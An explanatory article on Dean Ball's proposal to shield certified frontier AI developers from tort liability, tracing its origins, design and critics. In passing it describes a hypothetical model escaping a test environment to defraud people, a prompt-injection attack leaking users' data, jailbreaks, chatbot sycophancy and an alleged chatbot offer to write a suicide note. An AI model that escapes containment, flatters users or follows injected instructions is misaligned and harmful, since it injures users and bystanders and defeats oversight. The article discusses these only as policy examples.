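# Dean Ball's proposal to protect certified AI developers from tort liability

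## How the proposal works and where it came from

In spring 2025 the American policy analyst Dean W. Ball proposed that governments license private organizations to write safety standards for the companies that build the most advanced AI models, and to check that those companies comply. A company that volunteered for this oversight and earned certification would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

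Ball published two versions of the proposal, which differ on how much protection a company would get. The first was an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reposted it as *Putting Private AI Governance into Action*, and that copy is dated March 20, 2025. In April, Ball published a longer paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). State bills such as California's SB 813 took up related ideas, often with weaker protection or none.

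At the time, Ball held fellowships at the Mercatus Center, the Foundation for American Innovation and Fathom, a new nonprofit working on private governance of AI. He disclosed in the essay that the proposal reflected some of his work at Fathom, and that Fathom might pursue state policy on the same topics. He added that he had taken no part in political efforts on any legislation and had not drafted or reviewed the text of any bill.

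### Tort law in brief

A tort is a wrongful act that injures another person or damages their property. The victim can sue for compensation in a civil court, and tort liability is the duty to pay it. In the United States, most tort law is state law, so it varies by state. The American Law Institute, a private body of legal experts, publishes summaries of the rules, and these make the states' laws more similar.

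The usual ground for a tort claim is negligence, which means failure to take reasonable care. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to run a fraud. The victims can sue the fraudster, who may have vanished or have no money. They might also sue the company that built the chatbot for not putting better safeguards in place. They would have to show, roughly, that the company fell below the standard of care (the level of caution the law expects), that this failure led to their loss, and that this kind of loss was reasonably foreseeable. Under strict liability, by contrast, a defendant pays no matter how careful it was.

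Judges and juries largely decide, case by case, how much caution the law expects of an AI developer. Ball wrote in the April paper that some form of tort liability almost certainly applies to these companies already, and he called it America's default mechanism for governing frontier AI development ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current systems).

A safe harbor is a rule that bars certain claims against anyone who meets stated conditions. In the fraud example, a certified developer would show the court its certification, and the court would dismiss the victims' claim against the developer without asking whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. The victims could still sue the fraudster.

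### From SB 1047 to private certifiers

The proposal grew out of a fight over SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. Many AI companies had by then volunteered to test their models before release, but the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that no law required them to. Ball opposed the bill early. His first objections, printed in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), were to a requirement that developers guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no "hazardous capability". He thought such a guarantee would be very hard to give for a general-purpose tool.

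Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The next day, in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball wrote that the bill would have imposed a liability regime for large models, created an AI safety auditing industry with its own regulator, made data centers verify their customers' identities, protected whistleblowers, and started a public computing facility. He welcomed the veto because he thought the bill tried to do too much at once, but he suggested breaking it into smaller pieces and said that one of them, audits of frontier models, might lead to something sensible. On the Lawfare podcast that October, he also praised the idea of requiring developers to disclose their safety plans, partly because disclosure would help clarify what "reasonable care" meant.

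Ball's 2025 proposal keeps the audits but reverses the liability provisions. SB 1047 relied on negligence claims against developers to police harm that their customers do to third parties. Ball would bar those claims against any developer that submits to private oversight. In the March essay, he wrote that he now saw tort liability as one of the most severe risks to AI innovation, though a year earlier he would not have counted it among the major ones.

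The origins of the private half of the scheme are harder to trace. Ball later said that he had "hinted" at private governance in his writing for some months, but none of the 2024 titles in Hyperdimensional's *Sitemap* mentions it. The nearest forerunner, *Who Governs the Internet?*, from late April 2024, describes how the European Union requires Apple to police third-party app stores and can fine the company up to 10% of its global revenue if it does the job badly. Ball wrote that governments had become "a kind of meta-regulator", with technology companies doing the actual regulating. He expected bad consequences from taking this arrangement too far, and argued that governments should build up their own abilities instead.

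By early 2025 he had found a version he liked. In Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*, the essay that announced his Fathom fellowship, he argued that America should for now rely on private governance of AI at least as much as on laws and regulations. His reason was that nobody yet knew how to evaluate the safety of AI systems or even how to state the goals of regulation precisely. He distinguished private governance from self-government by the industry, arguing that private institutions could and should involve other parts of society, under government oversight. He said he still had to work out how those institutions should relate to the state, and he gave his answer in the March essay.

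Much of that answer comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. They first circulated their idea of "regulatory markets" in December 2019, and Ball names their 2023 version among his largest sources of inspiration. He notes that Anthropic would itself fall under his scheme. The journal version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), describes a system in which government licenses several private regulators, which compete for customers on cost and efficiency. The customers are the companies that government wants to regulate. They must buy regulatory services from one of the licensed regulators, but they can choose which one and switch to another.

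Ball's proposal makes participation voluntary. It relies on the safe harbor to get developers to join, whereas Hadfield and Clark rely on a legal mandate.

Ball also moves the power to set targets from government to the private organizations, which write the standards themselves. Government examines whether they are competent to do so. In a regulatory market, government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number (such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars) or as a principle, and a private regulator keeps its license only if its methods achieve that outcome. In Hadfield and Clark's example of biological weapons, government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. Experts would license only those companies whose testing gives high confidence that a model will not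 help non-state actors make listed toxins. Ball allows that lawmakers could later add measurable targets, such as the number of cases of property damage or injury involving a certifier's clients, once data on real incidents exist.

This second change matters more to the theory behind the idea. Hadfield and Clark object to industry standards because unelected people make choices about values, and their solution is publicly set outcomes. Ball's version starts without those outcomes, but it narrows the problem by confining certifiers to physical harm and loss of property, where people disagree less about what counts as a bad result.

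### The seven steps

The April paper sets out the scheme in seven steps:

1. A legislature authorizes a government commission to license private organizations, which Ball calls private governance bodies. Applicants must have technical and legal credibility and must demonstrate independence from industry.
2. An AI developer can opt in to certification by one of these bodies. The certification confirms that the developer meets the technical standards for safety and security that the body has published, and the body audits the developer once a year to see that it still does.
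3. In exchange, the developer receives a safe harbor from tort liability for harm that others cause by misusing its models.
4. The commission, or authorizing body, periodically audits each private governance body and decides whether to license it again.
5. The safe harbor does not apply to a developer whose conduct would legally qualify as reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
6. A private governance body can revoke a developer's safe harbor for non-compliance.
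7. The authorizing body can revoke the license of a private governance body that has behaved negligently, for example by ignoring a developer's breaches.

Under the fifth step, a certified developer loses its protection if it was grossly negligent, which means an extreme departure from reasonable care. A certified developer that was merely careless about misuse keeps its protection, and the victims lose a claim they would otherwise have had. Ball names no special tribunal to decide whether a developer was grossly negligent, so presumably a court would, and a victim who alleged gross negligence could still sue a certified developer.

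Ball leaves the content of the standards to the private governance bodies. Elsewhere in the paper, he gives examples of safeguards for which only a developer can take primary responsibility: checking training data for security vulnerabilities, hardening models against "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its own restrictions), monitoring usage for illicit requests, and giving models to the government for national-security tests before release. He prefers oversight of whole companies to oversight of single models because developers now update their models almost weekly. A private governance body could then also examine a firm's internal processes and the models the firm never releases.

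Ball concedes that independence from industry will be hard to secure. Some of the people with the right skills will come from the frontier companies and may have a financial stake in them. He suggests making staff sell such holdings, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and capping by law the share of staff with an industry background. He specified in the essay, but not in the paper, that the bodies would be nonprofits.

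A developer can also leave at any time, but it then loses its protection. In the essay, Ball described the arrangement as "all upside" for developers and acknowledged that it depends on how much the liability shield is worth to them. A company that does not fear lawsuits over misuse has little reason to accept the audits.

### The authorizing body

In the essay, Ball was willing to let a state attorney general do the licensing alone. By April he had settled on a commission with several members. In a federal version, some seats would automatically go to certain officials, such as the directors of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the government's measurement and standards agency) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Congress and the president would appoint the rest. States have no close equivalents to those offices, so a state commission might instead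 reserve seats for the attorney general and the heads of public research universities, with the governor and the legislature appointing the others. Ball would like the appointed members to come from outside government, for example from academic research.

The commission would have three powers: to approve or refuse applications, to investigate, and to revoke licenses. Ball wants the statute to limit the commission's review of applicants to whether they have the technical ability to carry out the certifications they plan, and to explicitly rule out other considerations.

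Ball would also deny the commission broad authority to issue its own binding regulations. He says this is to prevent mission creep and political interference. If the commission could write detailed rules, it could dictate the content of every standard, leaving the private bodies little to compete over.

Either a state or the federal government could adopt the scheme. Ball prefers a federal law because a state can shield developers only from claims under its own law. The same private governance bodies could work in many states at once, but a certified developer would still face tort claims under the law of any state that had not adopted the scheme.

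### What the safe harbor covers

In the March essay, Ball proposed giving certified developers a safe harbor from "all tort liability in that state". Read literally, this wording would have protected a company from a lawsuit by an employee who slipped on a wet floor in its offices.

The April paper proposes a much narrower protection, which covers only tort claims that arise from misuse of a frontier model by someone other than the developer. An employee who slips on a wet floor could still sue, as could a neighbor whose house is damaged when a badly run data center explodes. Developers would also remain liable for harm from their own use of their models. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from a secure environment during testing and starts to defraud people on the internet, and writes that the developer could and likely should face liability in that case.

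The protection also doesn't cover claims under statutes, including civil rights, consumer protection and environmental laws. Ball matches the protection to the risks that certifiers oversee. Those are injury and property loss, so certified developers get relief from tort law, which deals with these harms. Ball says that if legislators also wanted certifiers to police algorithmic bias, they would have to offer protection from civil rights claims in return. He excludes physical products such as self-driving cars, drones and robots, which he tentatively thinks existing law can handle.

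Ball pays little attention to a large class of cases, in which a customer uses an AI agent for an ordinary, lawful task and the agent makes a mistake that hurts a stranger. Under the paper's wording, the safe harbor would not apply because nobody misused the agent, so the stranger could sue the developer. But Ball does not discuss how to distinguish misuse from malfunction, and lawyers would argue about it.

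Ball regards a full safe harbor for misuse as the best incentive, but suggests that legislators could soften it by limiting it to incidents below a certain size. His example is property damage of less than $500 million, or a number of deaths below some threshold. Above the cap, protection could disappear or shrink to a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise. Ball notes that a cap would be difficult to apply because courts normally establish the size of a loss through litigation, which the safe harbor is meant to avoid. The statute would therefore have to name a neutral party to estimate the damage beforehand.

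The other option is to replace the safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption for every claim, large or small. This would give developers much less protection. Someone who sues for negligence ordinarily has to prove carelessness anyway, so the developer would mainly benefit from having certification count in its favor from the start. It would still have to defend the case. Ball expects some companies would then decline to join, but he thinks the spirit of the proposal would survive, especially under a federal law.

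### How one bad certifier exposes all its clients

If developers can choose their certifier, many may choose the most lenient one. Ball's safeguard against this is the seventh step, which he illustrates in the Hyperdimensional essay with two invented developers, "Ganthropic" and "BlopenAI". The same private governance body, "ARO", certifies both, and some observers suspect it of being lax.

Ganthropic releases a model that is vulnerable to a well-known prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Robust defenses exist, but they need a lot of computing power, which Ganthropic is short of. An attacker uses the flaw to make the system hand over its users' data, affecting hundreds of millions of people. Several state attorneys general jointly investigate ARO and discover handshake deals in which ARO let Ganthropic skip some of its obligations.

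ARO loses its license, so all its clients lose the safe harbor, including BlopenAI, which did nothing wrong. BlopenAI can apply to another private governance body for certification. Ganthropic will find this harder, since a new certifier would have to risk its own license by certifying a company with that record.

The collective penalty is deliberate. BlopenAI knew from the start that a scandal at any other ARO client could end its own protection, so it had a reason to pick a stricter certifier. In the April paper, Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and expects the authorizing body to use it only for serious misconduct. He does not say whether a developer in BlopenAI's position would also lose protection for misuse that happened while ARO's license was still valid. For a company with millions of customers, losing that earlier protection could matter far more than going a few weeks without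 protection between certifiers.

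## Ball's case for replacing liability with competing private certifiers

During the fight over SB 1047, Ball noticed that many people, himself included, were confused about how tort liability worked. He traced its history in American law back to the late 19th century and published the results in February 2025 in two newsletter essays, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* and *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He came away alarmed, concluding that lawsuits could greatly damage the AI industry even if no legislature passed another bill like SB 1047.

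Software companies had largely escaped tort law. Ball explains in Part II that courts mostly apply it to physical harm, that lawyers have struggled to define a programmer's standard of care, and that users agree to contracts disclaiming the developer's liability. But no statute protects software as such, and he saw the informal protection weakening. Apple had paid hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements and fines over the software that manages iPhone batteries. A federal appeals court had allowed a suit against Snap over a filter that showed users how fast they were moving, which plaintiffs linked to car crashes. AI negligence bills broader than SB 1047 were also advancing in the states, some with industry support. Ball thought that merely defending the status quo was the riskiest course for developers.

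### The history he wants AI to avoid

For most of American history, contracts settled who paid when something went wrong. Negligence claims against manufacturers usually failed, partly because one careless act by the victim could defeat the case. In the mid-20th century, judges and scholars such as Roger Traynor and Guido Calabresi decided this was unfair to people who bought mass-produced goods on take-it-or-leave-it terms. They loosened the rules on negligence and applied strict liability to products, expecting manufacturers to compete on safety and insure against the remaining accidents. According to Ball, people who want liability to start a "race to the top" in AI safety use the same reasoning.

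Ball thinks the experiment failed, and his main evidence is the insurance crisis of the 1980s. According to Part I, medical malpractice premiums rose 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s. Day care centers and town governments struggled to afford insurance, and some could not get it at all. Towns cancelled recreation programs and removed diving boards from swimming pools. Many vaccine makers closed or left the American market. Ball adds that new products are especially hard to insure because insurers have no accident record to base prices on. This problem applies to AI.

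Others dispute how much tort law contributes to such problems. The Economic Policy Institute denied that it caused the premium increases of the early 2000s or that there was a liability crisis then. Beider and Elliott (2003) reported in *The Economics of U.S. Tort Liability*, a Congressional Budget Office primer, that tort filings in 16 states rose 70% between 1975 and 1990 and then fell 19% by 2000, leaving fewer suits per resident than in 1975. Ball accepts that later reforms, such as caps on some damages and tougher rules on scientific evidence, made the system more predictable.

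Ball's history is also mostly about strict liability, whereas SB 1047 relied on negligence, which he calls much more lenient. He had to correct Part I because the American Law Institute has recommended a test closer to negligence for product design flaws since the late 1990s. The 1980s are therefore weak evidence of what negligence claims alone would do to AI companies. Ball answers that legal definitions erode, so a narrow rule would broaden over time.

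He also argues that tort law compensates victims poorly. In the April paper, Ball writes that victims receive roughly 50% of the money and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, a federal program that pays people without an ordinary lawsuit, delivers about 85%. These numbers are close to those in the Budget Office primer. In it, Beider and Elliott put the victims' share at 46 cents of each dollar spent directly on the tort system and the vaccine program's transaction costs at 15%. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform, a business group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, estimates the victims' share at 57%.

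The figures support a different reform from Ball's. The vaccine program pays the people it keeps out of court. Ball's plan has no fund, so the victims of a careless but certified developer would get nothing from it. Kyle Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes a scheme closer to the vaccine program, a federal statute modeled on workers' compensation that would pay set benefits and replace state tort claims for the harms it covers. Beider and Elliott doubt that a scheme for other torts could run as cheaply as the vaccine program, partly because someone would have to establish who caused each injury. They conclude that only deterrence or fairness can justify a system as expensive as tort law. If they are right, Ball needs certifiers to prevent harm at least as well as the threat of lawsuits does.

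### Why he thinks AI is a bad fit for the courts

Ball's simplest objection concerns who decides. Frontier AI raises technical questions on which the leading experts disagree, and a tort case would hand them to a judge and a jury with no special training. His example from outside AI is the weedkiller Roundup. A San Francisco jury awarded a groundskeeper with cancer $289 million, which appeals cut to $21 million, although the Environmental Protection Agency considers the product's main ingredient an unlikely carcinogen. (Experts were less united than Ball suggests: the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015.)

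Ball fears that America's first AI safety standards would depend on the peculiar facts of whichever case came first. Because the United States is competing with China and "every month matters", he thinks one bad ruling could do lasting damage. He also complains that almost all tort cases end in settlement or dismissal and so create no precedent. These two worries are in tension, since juries can't set standards often if few cases reach a verdict. But the prospect of an unpredictable verdict still affects what companies pay to settle.

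Ball's most original argument is that foreseeability stops limiting negligence claims when the product is intelligence. The limit works for a railroad, which people can misuse in only so many ways. But everything people do depends on intelligence, so a company that sells it could foresee almost any harm. Ball imagines a world where humans still have the minds of apes until someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. The finder fences off the spring and sells the water. Ball argues that the finder should not be liable forever for everything anyone does with human intelligence, at least if we want a "cognition industry" to last.

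The story leaves out the other half of a negligence claim, the failure to take reasonable care. The owner of the spring can take no precaution except refusing to sell, while an AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. So even if every harm were foreseeable, the developer would have to pay only for those caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Ketan Ramakrishnan treats this flexibility as a reason to prefer negligence for general-purpose models.

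Ball also worries that plaintiffs sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an agent that operates a computer by itself, which the Chinese startup Monica AI was marketing mostly to Westerners in early 2025. Manus ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and its lack of safeguards drew concern. If a firm deployed Manus and it hurt someone, Ball writes, Anthropic would be by far the easiest target, however little it had contributed to the harm.

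Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be in a worse position because they usually cannot monitor how people use their models, and users can remove the safeguards. Ball expects any liability regime to amount to strict liability for these developers, since a company that keeps its model on its own servers can always do more to prevent misuse. He suggests that open developers could have a certifier with its own standards, but admits he does not know how to resolve the underlying safety problem.

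One of Ball's better arguments for certification is that liability can discourage honesty. Suppose a developer discovers a rare but very serious danger that no outside researcher has noticed, and the fix is expensive. If the company publishes what it knows, it can no longer tell a court that the harm was unforeseeable, so it may keep quiet or avoid looking closely for such dangers. Certification would make disclosure less risky, because a victim of misuse could not sue a certified developer for ordinary negligence. Hiding the danger from its certifier might count as deceit, and the developer would then lose the safe harbor.

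### The comparison with telephones and electricity

Ball cites what he calls platform technologies as precedent. If someone uses the telephone to defraud thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay when its badly maintained lines start a fire, but not when a customer misuses electricity. Ball expects AI to become a similar foundation for other activity, and he thinks making developers pay for all misuse would ultimately mean charging them for the harms of civilization itself. He sees the same mistake in SB 222, a 2025 California bill, also by Senator Wiener, that would let people sue fossil fuel companies over the Los Angeles wildfires on the theory that climate change caused them.

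Ball concedes that many of these industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. He says lawmakers protected them because statutes and regulation deal with misuse better than lawsuits do. This weakens the comparison considerably, because the precedent supports trading immunity for binding public rules, and Ball wants private standards that developers can decline. Unlike a phone company, which cannot leave its regulator, an AI developer could leave its certifier at any time. In Ball's favor, a developer that declined the standards would get no immunity, so none would be protected without some oversight.

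Developers also have more control than phone companies, which connect calls without knowing what the callers will say. A developer shapes what its model will and won't do, and Ball's own list of safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests. He also imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day, and calls it unjust to leave the whole burden to the police and the taxpayer. He wants developers to bear a meaningful part of that burden, but through certification instead of tort claims.

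In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey doubt that any single rule can cover AI's many uses, and they favor different rules for different uses and harms. They argue that it would usually be unworkable to treat all AI as a product, to treat all of it as a service, or to give all of it immunity modeled on Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Ball's safe harbor is much narrower than the immunity they criticize, but it does treat every misuse of a frontier model alike, whether the result is a stolen password or a death.

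### Contracts, industry standards and a central regulator

After criticizing liability but before proposing private certifiers, Ball made his boldest suggestion in Part II, which was to bring back the contract. When a business wanted to use an AI agent, AI systems acting for the customer and the developer would quickly negotiate who should bear which risks. A florist might get generous cover and a hospital much less. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers who took part would receive protection from tort claims.

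Contracts are harder to apply to bystanders, who never signed one. Ball thought the contracts could set aside money for bystanders, but he accepted that they would be inadequate in a catastrophe, such as a pandemic that began by accident in a drug company's AI-assisted research. He did not expect lawsuits to prevent catastrophes either, because he believed managers tend to disregard such extreme losses.

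Ball also offered two compromises that were more familiar. In the first, developers would accept a central regulator, either a government agency or a private body like the one that oversees American securities brokers, in return for a safe harbor or firm limits on liability. In the second, companies or a standards body would write best practices, and anyone who followed them would be protected from lawsuits. A startup with a better idea could ignore the best practices and rely on insurance. The scheme he published a month later combines the government supervision of the first with the voluntary standards of the second, but drops the central regulator.

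### Why several certifiers and not one agency

Ball draws on public choice economics, which treats officials and lobbyists as people with interests of their own. Companies often "capture" their regulators, sometimes without any corruption, because the regulators depend on the companies' expertise. Ball is at least as worried about other groups lobbying a powerful AI agency. Doctors, lawyers, teachers, bankers and media companies stand to lose business, and they might press for a rule that a licensed professional must review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball cites a Nevada bill as an example. He thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly instead of passing them to a supposedly technical agency.

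Ball's practical objections are that agencies adopt technology slowly and that Congress may not fund the agencies. He cannot see how anyone would govern AI well without using it. His example of the funding problem is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties support the controls, yet the bureau works with outdated computer systems and faced a possible budget cut in early 2025. Ball expects philanthropists to fund private bodies more reliably. He also thinks companies would share sensitive safety information more freely with a neutral private organization than with an agency that might use it against them. He accepts that governments can hire good people, as the American and British AI safety institutes had done.

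Competing certifiers could try different methods at once. One might use AI to generate new safety tests, while another used AI agents to monitor compliance. Ball believes that advanced AI will change how people govern in ways nobody can yet predict, so he wants organizations that are free to experiment. Some could specialize in startups, open-weight models or health care. They could work in many states and countries, and legislators could later require methods that worked. Competition would also limit the usual growth in complexity and cost. A developer that preferred to risk lawsuits could decline to take part, which Ball regards as a kind of market test of the scheme.

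That test would show what developers prefer, but the people injured by misuse are not the certifiers' customers and have no say in whether a developer joins. Ball's proposal would also keep some of government's weaknesses, because the commission that licenses certifiers would need money and expertise. Interest groups could lobby the commission, though narrow powers would give them less to lobby for.

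Ball also thinks a quasi-official certificate could help AI companies sell to banks, hospitals and other cautious customers. If it helps enough, some developers might join without any protection from lawsuits, which would make the safe harbor less necessary as an incentive.

Mueller and Yoo (2025) support the private half of the plan in *Taking Standards Seriously*, arguing that voluntary standards usually keep up with technology better than regulation does. SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act both identified powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them. Months after SB 1047 was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with far less computing. Mueller and Yoo also warn against writing standards too soon, a danger Ball's certifiers would face from the start. In the 1980s an international body designed an elaborate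 set of computer networking standards in advance, and it lost to simpler internet protocols that engineers had already tested in working systems.

Mueller and Yoo, however, would keep tort liability. A developer could show that it had followed a respected standard, and a court could weigh that as evidence of reasonable care without having to accept it as proof. Mueller and Yoo count the risk of being sued among the reasons companies take safety seriously without new regulation. Ball also relies on the fear of lawsuits to attract developers to certification, but certification would then protect them from much of that liability.

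Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, makes a broader case for private experiments in *The Case for Private AI Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review. He notes that even a small startup may have more users than Wyoming has residents, and that it can measure a new policy's effects and change course quickly. He favors "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies share more information with the government in exchange for lighter consequences for certain harms. He admits that companies may hide their results and that his argument depends on a healthy market. His sandboxes broadly resemble Ball's plan, but he does not propose a safe harbor from tort claims.

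### The lawsuits that followed

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT gave him practical help and offered to write a suicide note with him. They seek damages for negligence and a defective product. They also want the court to order age checks, parental controls and quarterly audits by an independent monitor under California's Unfair Competition Law.

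Ball responded that month with the essay *For All Issues So Triable*, in which he found it hard to see the case as anything other than "the tort system working as designed". A central issue was sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. Ball pointed out that none of the EU's AI Act, SB 1047 and Colorado's AI law mentioned it. Policy experts had concentrated on hypothetical dangers and missed this one, whereas a lawsuit starts from an injury that has already happened. He admitted that the criticism applied to his own writing. It also applies to his scheme, since private certifiers would have to write their standards before they knew which harms would matter.

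Ball still believed that unchecked tort law could crush the American AI industry, and wrote that *Raine* was not the kind of case he had been criticizing. But he now wanted legislation to guide judges in applying tort law to AI, and specified that it would not be a liability shield.

The safe harbor in Ball's April paper would probably not have blocked the case even if OpenAI had been certified. Ball designed it for harm that a developer's customers do to other people, and Raine was the user. OpenAI could still have tried to invoke it, because parts of the paper refer only to "user misuse" and the complaint says that Raine got around the model's restrictions by claiming to be writing fiction. The claim under the Unfair Competition Law would have survived either way, because the safe harbor does not cover statutory claims. Under the March essay's wording, which covered all tort liability,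 Raine's parents would have lost their tort claims unless they could prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.

*Raine* followed a similar suit against Character.AI, which Ball mentions in Part II, over its models' alleged role in the suicide of a Florida boy. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Damning Year of Legal Battles Exposes Cost of Moving Fast* lists *Raine* as ongoing alongside copyright claims against OpenAI by the Authors Guild, The New York Times and others. The safe harbor would not affect the copyright claims either, because they rest on statute.

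Ball was right that plaintiffs would sue AI developers under existing law. His fear that claims over third-party misuse would cripple the industry is harder to judge from these cases, because *Raine* and the Character.AI suit concern harm to a user and the others concern copyright.

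## The case for keeping developers liable, and doubts about private certifiers

Ball's critics mostly agree with him that courts alone cannot govern frontier AI. But they object to giving developers protection from tort liability in return for accepting oversight, and they doubt that private certifiers would be strict or skilled enough to justify that protection.

### Outcomes or process

A certificate shows that a developer followed approved procedures, whereas a lawsuit starts from the harm. A reader commenting on Ball's March essay on Hyperdimensional said a full exemption from liability was too extreme because no set of rules could cover every risk. The reader argued that companies would think harder about dangers the rules didn't list if they expected to pay for bad outcomes.

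Ten months before Ball's essay, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explained in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that judges usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. A company that obeys every rule can still lose in court if it skipped a precaution that its competitors commonly take, so it has a reason to do more than the rules require. A shield that depends only on meeting a set standard weakens that reason. The three authors did not rule out such shields, but they feared that these would freeze safety practices while the science was still young.

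Negligence law may reward extra effort less than this suggests. According to an essay in Noema, developers are liable only if they failed to adopt well-established precautions, so a company faces little risk of liability for never inventing new ones. Certifiers could also revise their standards every year and apply them to all their clients, while a tort case can take years or decades. Van der Merwe and colleagues concede that tort law is slow, and would choose regulation if they had to pick one. They add that someone who loses a bank password to a hacker may never learn that AI was involved.

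Liability is weakest against catastrophes, because a court cannot take more from a company than it owns. Ball says a catastrophe would threaten the survival of every developer except the technology giants, but he thinks managers disregard such extreme losses anyway. Worse, Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a developer that has already caused ruinous harm might race to build a more powerful system before the case reaches judgment, because that system could earn enough to save the company.

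In reply to the same reader, Ball repeated that protection could weaken above a certain size of harm. The cap he suggests in his paper would restore liability only for very large harms. This would still have some deterrent effect, since the biggest developers could pay a judgment of a few billion dollars and would want to avoid it. But lawsuits are better at deterring smaller harms, and for those a certified developer could not be sued for ordinary carelessness about misuse.

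Ramakrishnan would make it easier to sue. Someone who claims negligence today often needs an expert to explain what the developer did wrong, and many qualified experts used to work for AI companies, may still own shares in them, or rely on them for access to models. He proposes a "malfunction doctrine", which already exists in product liability law. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, that alone would get the case to a jury. The jury could still find that the developer had taken reasonable care.

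He also wants courts to recognize a duty to guard against releasing AI agents that commit fraud. Negligence law generally doesn't cover people who have lost only money, so many fraud victims may currently have no claim against a developer. If so, the safe harbor is worth less to developers than Ball's examples of fraud imply, and it would take less away from those victims.

Another reader asked Ball what would happen if a certified startup's financial agent cheated elderly clients out of millions of dollars. Ball replied that it would depend on facts such as whether the startup ran the agent itself or sold the model to other firms. He thought a company following basic standards in good faith would catch such behavior early, so a failure this bad would probably indicate malfeasance. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine also involves inferring fault from a bad outcome. But where Ball's safe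 harbor applied, the clients would have to prove recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, while under Ramakrishnan's rule they would only have to persuade a jury that the startup was careless.

Ramakrishnan nevertheless shares Ball's worry that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers that fail to investigate risks or hire independent auditors, and personal liability for directors whose companies skipped such audits before a catastrophe. He doubts that these measures would be enough. In 2024 he argued in The Wall Street Journal for regulating AI through tort law, because dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging, and he wanted the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks, supervised by officials or independent private firms. Those firms could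 closely resemble Ball's certifiers, but their oversight would be mandatory, and Ramakrishnan does not offer developers immunity in return.

### Whether the scheme needs bad liability law

In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht supports Ball's general direction but thinks the scheme depends on keeping a bad legal system. Developers join to escape liability. If legislators reformed tort law so that careful developers had little to fear, the protection would be worth much less and fewer would join. Legislators who want certification to succeed therefore have a reason to leave the law unpredictable.

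Ball rejected the "casino" of seemingly random liability. Leicht answers that the plan would still leave developers who lose certification, and inventors of other new technologies, exposed to it. He also questions whether voluntary participation puts the scheme to a market test. If the alternative is intolerable, developers will accept mediocre certifiers, so their decision to join will be weak evidence that the scheme works.

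This objection is strongest against a scheme whose only attraction is immunity, but certification could have other uses. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Miles Brundage, the former policy chief, suggests that large companies may demand audits before they buy AI models. Insurers that cover businesses against disruption may want them too. Neither demand would depend on developers fearing lawsuits. However, after the *Raine* lawsuit, Ball wanted legislation to guide judges in AI cases. That conflicts with his original incentive, because developers gain less from avoiding these cases as they become more predictable.

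Some developers might not care about lawsuits. Leicht imagines a company that believes its next model will transform the world and expects any later court case to be trivial by comparison. Such a company could leave the scheme just before its most dangerous release, and the certifier couldn't stop it. It would presumably ignore ordinary tort law as well, so the example supports giving government the power to block a release rather than leaving matters to the courts.

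Officials would need expertise to use that power well. Leicht fears that once private bodies handle the everyday work, politicians will see less reason to pay for public expertise, and it will decline. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* similarly warns that pure self-regulation can reduce political support for binding rules. The public commission and the national-security testing that Ball favors could keep some expertise in government, but his scheme does not guarantee it. In *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* (The Dispatch, July 2025), Leicht accepts private governance only if governments also build their own capacity.

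Secrecy could also shrink the market for certifiers. A government that sees frontier models as strategic assets might exempt favored developers from private oversight, arguing that it cannot trust outsiders with their secrets. Or it might require certifiers to meet expensive security standards. Leicht considers the second outcome less harmful, but it would still protect established certifiers from new competitors and let officials indirectly decide who could enter the market.

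### Who disciplines the certifier

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A strict agency risked losing business, and the agencies gave good ratings to very risky investments. Leicht mentions this precedent in The Dispatch, and the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) bases his argument on it in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Ball relies on competition to make certifiers better, but Weil expects it to make them more lenient because developers choose their own certifiers.

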